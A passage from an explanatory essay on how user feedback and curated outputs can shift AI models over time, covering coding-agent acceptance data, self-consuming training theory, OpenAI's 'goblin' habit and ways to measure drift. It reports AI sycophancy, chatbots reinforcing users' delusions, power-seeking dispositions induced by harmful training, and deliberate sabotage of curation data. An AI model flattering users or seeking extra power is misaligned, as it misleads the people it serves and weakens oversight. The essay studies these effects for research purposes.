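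The acceptance rate also rose among users outside the company, from 25.0% with the earlier model to 37.6% with Echo, so the model had evidently learned more than the habits of Tencent's staff. Other companies may tailor their tools more narrowly. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. GitHub is considering adjusting how often its tool makes suggestions based on each developer's reactions, because some developers found the suggestions too frequent and others wanted more of them.

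### Kept code and liked answers

Programmers can check suggested code by running it. If it crashes or fails a test, they have a reason to reject it, even if they liked how it looked. Users can't check most chat answers this way, such as a reply about whether they were right to shout at a sister.

The value of this check depends on how much more often people keep correct work than faulty work:

odds of being correct, once kept = odds before × P(kept if correct) / P(kept if faulty).

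A kept edit can be much better evidence of quality than a like. In an invented example, suppose half of a coding agent's edits are correct, and programmers keep 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the faulty ones. Then 75% of the kept edits are correct. Suppose also that half of a model's advice is sound, and users like 60% of the sound answers and 50% of the unsound ones. Then only about 55% of the liked answers are sound.

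Programmers reject much of the code that agents write. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Baumann and colleagues analysed 6,000 sessions with coding agents and found that only 44% of the agents' code survived into final commits, the versions saved in a project's history. But code also disappears when plans change, and some rejected code was correct.

How long a company waits before measuring what users keep also matters. The Copilot teams count how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes. They suspected that people were accepting promising beginnings and then rewriting them, so they trained the model to give more complete suggestions. But a longer suggestion can raise the count even if users keep the same fraction of it, and five minutes is rarely enough to find a subtle bug. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour. Jackson and colleagues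 expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, since users will judge a finished result.

### Faulty code that stays

If programmers accept edits without reading or testing them, they keep 90% of the faulty ones as well as 90% of the correct ones. The ratio in the formula is then 1, so keeping an edit is no evidence that it works.

Several studies suggest that people often check AI-written code too little. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers found an agent's code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and the agent may have written them. The paper also cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe it was secure. Training that rewarded kept code would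 have rewarded these security flaws too.

Developers can also remain sure of their judgement when they have trouble telling correct AI output from incorrect output, according to evidence cited in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). In a user study of web development, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who automatically accepted an agent's changes understood their own code less well. This difference may partly reflect who chooses to work that way, but people who don't understand the code are less likely to notice errors in it.

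*From Delegation to Action Approval* cites research showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. An interruption from someone who is watching may be more useful for training than many approvals given in advance.

Code that works can still be a bad answer. If a programmer insists on storing passwords as plain text, she will probably keep an edit that does so and reject one that protects them. Running the program won't reveal the mistake. Training on her choice would reward the model for going along with her, much as training on likes can reward a chatbot for agreeing.

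## When selected outputs become training data for later models

Companies can retrain coding tools on users' choices within hours, but those choices can also affect later models without any company recording them. People publish the AI-written text and pictures they like and discard the rest. If a developer later collects training data from the web, it gets the published outputs but not the discarded ones. The next model learns to imitate that data, and people again publish the outputs they like best.

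The image generator Midjourney shows users four pictures for each request. Users can ask for a larger version of one they like, and the public dataset JourneyDB contains only the pictures that users enlarged. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) start from this example and ask what happens if each generation of a model trains on outputs that people selected from the last one. They call this selection curation. The developer needs no ratings or rejected pictures, and may not know that anyone selected the data.

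### How selection changes the next model

In the theory, a model produces K outputs and a user keeps one. Each output x has a reward r(x), which here stands for how much users like it. The probability that the user keeps output x₁ is

e^r(x₁) / (e^r(x₁) + e^r(x₂) + … + e^r(x_K)).

With two outputs, this is the formula that reward models use for paired choices. The next model then learns to produce each kind of output exactly as often as it occurs among the kept ones. If K is large, the probability of output x changes from pₜ(x) in generation t to

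pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × e^r(x) / Zₜ,

where Zₜ is the average of e^r over everything generation t produces. An output becomes more common if its e^r is above the current average and rarer if it is below.

According to Ferbach and colleagues, t generations of selection have the same effect as one round of reinforcement learning in which the penalty for departing from the original model has a weight of 1/t, so the penalty weakens with each generation. They call this surprising because the developer only trains the model to imitate data and never calculates a reward.

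Suppose a model writes personal introductions in three styles. Gushing ones have a reward of 1, friendly ones 0.5 and plain ones 0, so a user choosing between two would pick a gushing one over a plain one 73% of the time and over a friendly one 62%. The table assumes that K is large and that each generation of the model trains only on the introductions users kept from the previous generation.

| Generation | Gushing | Friendly | Plain |
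|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| 2 | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| 3 | 69% | 23% | 9% |
| 5 | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |

Friendly introductions become slightly more common at first because users like them more than the average introduction. They start to become less common once gushing introductions, which users like slightly more, have raised the average. A style that users like can therefore almost disappear if they like another style slightly more.

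The change is slower when users choose from fewer outputs. Gushing introductions would reach 30% in the first generation if users chose from four, and 26% if they chose from two.

### Higher reward and less variety

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every generation by at least

((K − 1) / K) × Var(e^r) / e^r*,

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much e^r differs between outputs, and r* is the highest reward the first model can reach. In the example, this guarantees a rise of 0.16 in the first generation, and the actual rise is 0.28, from 1.54 to 1.82.

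Improvement and loss of variety go together because selection can raise the average reward only while users like some outputs more than others, and it removes those differences as it proceeds. The average eventually approaches its maximum and the variance approaches zero. If the first model already produces some outputs with the highest reward, later models converge on those outputs, in the same relative proportions as before, so variety remains only among outputs that users like exactly equally. Under these assumptions, selection can't create a kind of output that the first model never produced.

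The team tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as planes and frogs. In each round, a model generated 50,000 pictures and then trained on 2,500 selected ones. An image classifier stood in for the users. When the reward was the classifier's estimate of how likely a picture was to show a plane, the model was producing almost only planes within ten rounds.

In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence, whichever class it assigned to the picture. The reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the mix of classes became increasingly uneven. Similarly, goodbyes spread in Meta's experiment because they happened to occur in messages that users liked.

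Models can also lose variety without any selection by users. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that repeatedly training models on their own unselected outputs makes unusual outputs disappear. A narrower range of answers is therefore weak evidence of users' influence unless the remaining answers are the ones users preferred.

### Adding human-made data

Training data from the web still includes plenty of human work, which counteracts the selection. Suppose half of each generation's training data in the example is human-written introductions in the original proportions. After ten generations, the model writes 38% gushing, 27% friendly and 34% plain introductions, and the shares hardly change after that. Users' preference has nearly doubled the share of gushing introductions, but the human data keeps the other styles from disappearing.

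Ferbach and colleagues prove that a mixture of this kind still raises the average of e^r above its original level. They also prove that the model's KL divergence from the original data is limited if that data makes up more than 1 − 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of pictures to choose from (more than 75% for four pictures). In their experiment with two-thirds real pictures, the ten classes stayed roughly equally common, while the reward rose and then levelled off.

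In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) find that the same threshold guarantees stability. Above it, the model settles on the same final mix wherever it starts, and a small change in what users like changes that mix only slightly. Without original data, two equally popular styles keep their relative shares indefinitely, but if one has a reward just 0.01 higher, it eventually replaces the other.

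Meeting the threshold is sufficient but not necessary. The introductions settle even when only half the data comes from humans, although the threshold would be close to 100% for a very large K.

This remedy is hard to apply because people increasingly struggle to tell real data from generated data, as Wei and Zhang (2025) note in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*. LAION-5B, a large set of web images used for training, already contained generated pictures when Ferbach and colleagues wrote. The "human" data a developer adds may therefore include outputs that people selected from earlier models.

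### Users with different preferences

The theory so far gives all users the same reward function, but some people want gushing introductions and others want plain ones. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, show that this can preserve variety even without human data. One group, with reward r₁, makes a share q of the choices, and another, with reward r₂, makes the rest. For large K,

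pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × [q × e^r₁(x) / Z₁ + (1 − q) × e^r₂(x) / Z₂],

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of e^r₁ and e^r₂ over the current model's outputs.

Because each group has its own average, one group does not automatically take over. As gushing introductions spread, Z₁ rises, so each one gets a smaller boost from the first group's choices. The second group still makes its full share of the choices, and it picks the plain introductions that remain.

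Suppose half the users give the rewards in the example and the other half give the reverse, with 1 for plain introductions and 0 for gushing ones. The formula then leads to half gushing and half plain introductions. Friendly ones disappear because each group usually chooses its own favourite. But if both groups gave friendly introductions a reward above about 0.62, these would replace the other two. Falahati and colleagues found a similar switch in a simulation. When they moved the two groups' favourites close together, the model stopped producing both favourites and converged on a compromise.

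In the example with opposing rewards, a minority's favourite style still disappears if the minority makes fewer than 1/(1 + e), or about 27%, of the choices. If the rewards differed by 3 instead of 1, the threshold would be about 5%. People with strong preferences are therefore better protected than people with mild ones. Only choices that reach the training data count towards this share, so a small group that publishes a lot can have more influence than a large one that publishes little.

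The team's experiment with CIFAR-10 pictures shows how much balance matters. Each simulated group preferred a different class. The team measured variety by entropy, and the last column converts each entropy value into the number of equally common classes that would produce it.

| Simulated groups | Share of choices | Entropy | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 0.03 | 1.0 |
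| Two | 30% and 70% | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Two | 40% and 60% | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| Two | 50% each | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| Five | 20% each | 1.69 | 5.4 |

A group with 30% of the choices preserved almost no variety, while one with 40% preserved a good deal. Even with five equal groups, much less variety remained than in the original data, which had ten equally common classes.

Zhao and colleagues also allow users to disagree, but without reference data their model still converges on the outputs with the highest average appeal. This is because they vary each output's appeal randomly and independently, and this variation averages out over many choices. In Falahati and colleagues' theory, by contrast, each user applies one consistent taste to all the outputs in front of them. Lasting differences between groups can therefore protect variety in a way that random disagreement doesn't.

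### Sabotage and other companies' models

Some users may select bad outputs on purpose. Wei and Zhang consider a company that pays people to do this on a rival's platform to make the rival's next model worse for its genuine users. They prove that the average of e^r, where r is the genuine users' reward, still rises if the other users' reward function is positively correlated with theirs. This may be true of careless users, whose choices are noisy but still tend in the right direction. If the correlation is negative, the rise is no longer guaranteed, and the average may fluctuate without reaching its maximum.

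A larger share of human-made data limits the possible damage but does not restore the guarantee, because the lower bound that Wei and Zhang prove is still below the level of the human data itself. In their experiments, attacks they designed to reverse a limited number of choices made models less aligned with users' preferences.

Their formula for saboteurs has the same form as Falahati and colleagues' formula for a group with different tastes. In the example, people who deliberately reversed everyone else's preferences would also need to make about 27% of the choices to keep their preferred style from disappearing. A training process that preserves minority tastes will therefore preserve sabotage too, unless the developer can distinguish the two using information other than the choices.

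Selection can also go wrong when everyone is sincere, because web data mixes the outputs of many companies' models. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) simulated two image models that trained partly on each other's pictures. One model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. The team began with 8,000 training pictures per round, half real and half selected, then added 2,000 selected pictures to the warm model's data.

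When no more than 30% of the warm model's generated data came from the other model, adding more human-selected pictures made its output more appealing to its own users. With a larger share from the other model, adding more could make its output less appealing, because many of the added pictures came from a model whose users wanted the opposite. A developer can therefore collect more human-selected data and end up with a model whose output its own users like less. The team proves that the two models settle into a stable state if both use enough real data.

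### When the company selects first

Companies usually filter a model's outputs before users choose among them. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2025) adds this step to the theory. In each round, the company selects the outputs that train the model, the public selects from what the new model produces, and those choices join the data for the next round.

If the company and the public share some favourites, the theory predicts that only those survive. If they share none, the company's favourites survive and the public can only choose among them. The team also proves that when the two sides' favourites differ, no process of this kind can meet three conditions at once: keeping what each side alone likes best, giving both sides equal influence and reaching the same result from any starting point.

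The company's advantage depends on how the public's choices are fed back into training. If every output had to pass both filters with the simple weights used earlier, the two rewards would add up, and it wouldn't matter whether the company or the public filtered first.

The team's test with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, only weakly supports the theory. The company's preferred reply length is three or four words in the results but one to three in the description of the set-up. The public preferred five or six words, and the average settled at around four. That average would match the company's preference under the first range but be a compromise under the second.

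### The goblins in OpenAI's models

An episode at OpenAI shows how a company's own selection of outputs can spread a habit and help it persist. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words typically appeared in metaphors that had nothing to do with folklore. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI found the increase while investigating its verbal habits. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, since a word can remain uncommon even after a large relative increase.

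The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced much of it to "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which made mentions per response about 78 times as frequent as in the rest of ChatGPT.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a reward meant to encourage Nerdy's playful style. The company later compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. This percentage measures how consistent the tendency was across datasets, not how large it was.

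OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. Yet as creature words became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. This is good evidence that the habit spread beyond the setting where OpenAI rewarded it, which can happen because the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words such as "goblin" became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. But GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality, used them more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI searched the example answers that GPT-5.5 had learned to imitate and found many containing "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. According to OpenAI, the reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, and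 reusing some of those outputs as training examples made the words more common still.

That is the loop in Ferbach and colleagues' theory, with the company selecting the outputs. The evidence for the last step is weaker than the evidence for the spread. GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so the reward itself may still have been in use. OpenAI also does not report training one version with the reused outputs and another without them.

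The episode shows that a small preference in one part of training can affect answers elsewhere, and that the resulting habit can outlast the feature it came from. It is not evidence that users' preferences caused drift, because OpenAI designed the reward, which did not consist of users' votes. Some users chose the Nerdy personality, but they were not thereby asking for goblins, and their choice did not determine what the reward favoured. A preference that entered training through users' ratings might spread in the same way, but this case did not test that.

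### Filtering the data

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request. OpenAI has also published a command that users can run to remove the instruction.

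A model's habit of mentioning goblins is fairly easy to filter because a program can search for the word. Someone still has to check how such words are used, since OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Undeserved agreement with a user is much harder to filter because no particular word marks it. Williams and colleagues found harmful advice hard to filter too.

Developers also can't filter out a habit until somebody notices it. OpenAI first measured the goblins in November 2025 but found their source only after releasing GPT-5.4 the following year, when the next model was already in training.

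## How to tell preference-driven drift from other changes

Suppose the user who asked for a paragraph about herself has used the same chatbot for eight months. She feels it has "learned" her because its drafts sound more like her and it takes her side more often. Her ratings may have contributed if the company trained on them, but they would be only a tiny share of everyone's feedback. Several other causes would give her the same impression.

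| Explanation | What happened | A check she could make |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The company replaced the model, perhaps for reasons unrelated to feedback | Compare the date of the change with the release notes |
| New hidden instructions | The company rewrote the text it places before every conversation | Look for an announcement, though there may be none |
| Longer context | Earlier messages in the same conversation shaped the reply | Ask again in a new conversation |
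| Memory | The product added notes about her | Ask again with memory switched off |
| Chance | Answers vary from one attempt to the next | Send the same prompt ten times |
| Change in the user | She words her requests differently, asks about other things or judges the answers differently | Resend an old prompt word for word |

It is easy to underestimate how often streaks of agreement occur by chance. If one answer in five endorses a user's side, the probability that three given answers in a row all do so is only 0.8%. But over 200 separate conversations she can expect one or two streaks of three, and she is more likely to remember them than the mixed results in between.

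### How users change

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studies how people's requests change as they gain experience. It uses 139,535 sessions from 7,955 users of WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that people agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. It looks only at the first message of each session and separates the task from the words around it. In "please write a Python program", "please" is the wording and the rest is the task.

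The 2,032 most regular users kept bringing new kinds of task, about two for every three sessions. But within about five sessions, the average user had settled on two to four ways of wording requests and rarely added another. These habits differed between users, so they were not all discovering the same best way to write a prompt.

People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. This may be because early choices stick, or because those people were already polite. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by giving each user a baseline tendency in their statistical model. But whether someone wrote "please" early on is also fixed for each user, so they can't fully separate its effect from that of a lasting habit. They acknowledge that chat logs like these can't establish causes.

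Someone who words her requests in the same few ways will probably get answers in a similar style, which could feel as if the chatbot had adapted to her taste. But wording that settled in the first five sessions poorly explains a change in the sixth month, and a change in what she asks about explains it better. Users worded requests for social and emotional support very differently from their other requests, so a person who began with spreadsheets and now asks about family arguments is giving the model a different kind of text.

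New models also disturb these habits. The team found 246 users who had more than three sessions with GPT-3.5 and then more than three with GPT-4. The wording of their first GPT-4 requests differed more from that of their last GPT-3.5 requests than those last requests had differed from one another. These users chose when to switch, so the new model may not be the only reason for the change. But if people experiment again after an update, comparing a user's chats from before and after the update won't separate changes in the model from changes in the user.

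A user's judgement can change even if her prompts don't. During a 2023 debate about whether GPT-4 had got worse, Simon Willison thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off (*Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*).

### Early measurements of ChatGPT

That debate followed one of the first attempts to measure change with fixed prompts. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including one that asked whether a number was prime.

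The first version of the study used only prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so a change in the default guess looked like a collapse in mathematical ability. They distinguished a model's capability from its behaviour, since a model may be able to do something but not do it in response to a particular prompt.

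Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to 500 primes. Between the March and June versions, GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March version of GPT-4 got most numbers of both kinds right, so its score in the revised test did not come from giving the same answer every time. But that score depended heavily on an instruction in the prompt to think step by step, without which the March version scored only 59.6%. The June version mostly did not follow the instruction, and the average answer length fell from 638 characters to about four. The revised test shows a large change in behaviour, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had lost the ability to do the task.

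*ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT over several months and found that its scores changed in steps. On a reading test, for example, its score fell from 58% in March to 48% in April. Results were stable in April and May, then changed again between June and July. This pattern suggests that the changes came from new versions rather than from a model gradually adapting to its users. Feedback could still have played a part, because a model trained on feedback would also reach users as a new version.

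### An instrument with a known error

Before attributing a change to a cause, a researcher has to know how much the measurement varies when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a test designed to address this problem. "Disposition" here means a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests.

The main test has 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model would take more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. Another AI model classifies the answers. Kaplan first ran every version of each model twice and compared the two sets of answers. Because both runs used the same version, the true difference was zero, but the measured difference was typically about three percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

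The smallest change the test can reliably detect is

(1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE,

where SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measured difference. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Because SE shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions. For the main test, the limit ranged from about three points to about 11, depending on the model and its settings. Six wordings of one question count for less than six separate questions, because their answers tend to agree.

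Kaplan then created drift of known strength by training copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers. This comparison is needed because harmless training also changes a model. With reasoning off, the copy trained on correct answers refused harmful requests 31 percentage points less often than the original did.

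| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off | Shift in internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

The middle columns show the percentage-point change in how often the model declined the extra resources or power. The last column shows how far its internal activity moved in a direction associated with power-seeking, as a share of the movement in the fully harmful copy.

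With reasoning on, a copy trained on 75% harmful answers looked the same as one trained on correct answers. With reasoning off, the same weights behaved very differently. In a separate run with the same share of harmful answers, even 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, reduced the change from 21 points to five. The written reasoning was about as well behaved as the answers, so it did not contain bad intentions that the answers concealed. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, or that reasoning gives its earlier safety training a chance to take effect.

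A company that trains on ratings and tests the model only with reasoning on could therefore miss a change that appears when someone shortens or disables reasoning to save money. But the result comes from harmful examples rather than users' ratings, and Kaplan tested only two small models. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning stage, changed steadily as the dose of harmful examples increased.

Overall scores can also hide drift. In a preliminary run, the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points, but the average across all seven tendencies did not change detectably. A test for the effect of users' approval therefore needs questions about the specific behaviour users favour. It also needs many answers. Reliably detecting a three-point difference in sycophancy, the largest in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' training experiment, would take roughly 4,100 independent answers from each version,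 or fewer if pairing answers to the same prompts removed enough of the noise.

### Results from another date or product

Even a precise measurement may describe only the model version the researcher tested that day. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models to decide how much to invest in a start-up whose founder varied only in name and university. He sent 5,400 requests to a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and repeated them with identical prompts a year later.

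The model favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the gap in investment fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. An advantage for founders with French names disappeared. The overall pattern of nine effects changed more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), though no single change was significant under the strictest test. A further repeat five weeks later showed no detectable change.

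Companies use dated names to identify fixed versions, so new feedback is an unlikely cause when the behaviour of a dated version changes. Facchini could not identify the actual cause. OpenAI says it changes its computing set-up a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 with a new safety filter but the same weights. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash in October. An outsider who noticed the effects of any of these changes could easily mistake them for retraining.

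A model name is even less reliable if the company can point it to newer versions. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested GPT-5 through the API (the connection software uses to send requests to a model) in 14 long conversations with a simulated user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025, harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, outweighed helpful behaviour, such as pushing back, by about ten to one. In October, under the same name, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar margin. The sample is small, and the August figures came from an earlier benchmark, but GPT-4o's results barely changed over the same period.

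Most researchers use the API, but most people use an app or website, where the company may add instructions, filters and other features. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent the same interpersonal conflicts to four chatbots through both routes and collected 57,000 responses. They counted how often the chatbots validated the user, softened criticism, accepted the user's framing, and told both parties to the same conflict that they were not at fault.

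Across these measures, the rate was higher on the website than through the API for ChatGPT (81.6% versus 63.6%), Claude (63.8% versus 45.4%) and Gemini (57.4% versus 47.1%), but lower for DeepSeek (60.5% versus 68.3%). DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82.3% of conflicts through the API but only 43.0% on the website. The study can't identify which product features caused the gaps, and some of the softer replies may have been appropriate.

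A before-and-after comparison has to access the model the same way both times. A researcher who measured ChatGPT through the API in spring and on the website in autumn could find an 18-point rise in sycophancy even if neither the model nor the product had changed. She couldn't correct for this with a standard adjustment, because the gap varies by model and behaviour. For example, Kirgis and colleagues found GPT-4o worse through the API than in the chat interface.

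### A test that could identify the cause

Fixed prompts and a known error can establish that a model changed, but not why. A company could test whether users' choices were the cause as follows:

1. Ask a separate group of users to choose between pairs of answers, without telling them which model wrote which, to establish what users favour.
2. Train several copies of one model with the same data and amount of training, varying only the weight on user feedback. Some copies get a weight of zero. Assign the weights to training runs at random, with several runs for each weight.
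3. Randomly assign users to the copies and keep them there.
4. Use each group's feedback to train the next version of its own copy, at the same weight, for several rounds.
5. Before training and after every round, give all the copies the same prompts many times, with the same hidden instructions and no memory. Test with reasoning on and off.

The effect of feedback after each round is the difference between the copies trained with it and those trained without it. Suppose sycophancy starts at 20% and rises to 29% with feedback and 24% without. Feedback then accounts for five percentage points of the rise, but a before-and-after comparison would put its effect at nine. The evidence for preference-driven drift is much stronger if the effect also grows with the weight given to feedback and is in the direction the separate group preferred.

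Another set of copies could train on ratings shuffled at random among the answers, so that the ratings carry no information about what users like. If these copies changed as much as the others, the cause would be the extra training rather than users' preferences. Some of the test prompts should also include notes about different kinds of user. The model in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned to treat 2% of users differently, and an average would hide that.

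Several published studies have parts of this design.

| Study | Whose feedback | Varied only the feedback | Repeated training on new feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, Meta AI | Real users | Yes, with three weights | No |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | An AI judge | Yes, with opposite instructions to the judge | No, but they tested sycophancy at several points in training |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Partly, by changing what users rewarded | Yes |
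| Jackson and colleagues, Cursor | Real users | No published comparison | Yes |

Meta's experiment comes closest to separating preference-driven drift from other changes. It would supply most of the missing evidence if it also used a fixed set of prompts to measure how often the model agrees with users who are wrong, and repeated the training with newly collected heart reactions.

Companies already train alternative versions and assign users to them at random, so the main obstacles to this test are the cost of extra training runs and the risk of exposing users to a version that might become more sycophantic. A company could reduce that risk by stopping the test if sycophancy passed a preset limit. Outsiders could run a smaller test by training copies of an open-weight model on public votes, such as those from Chatbot Arena, with the votes shuffled for some copies and not for others. This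 would test whether real preferences change a model in one round, but not the full feedback loop, because the voters would not be reacting to the new model's answers.
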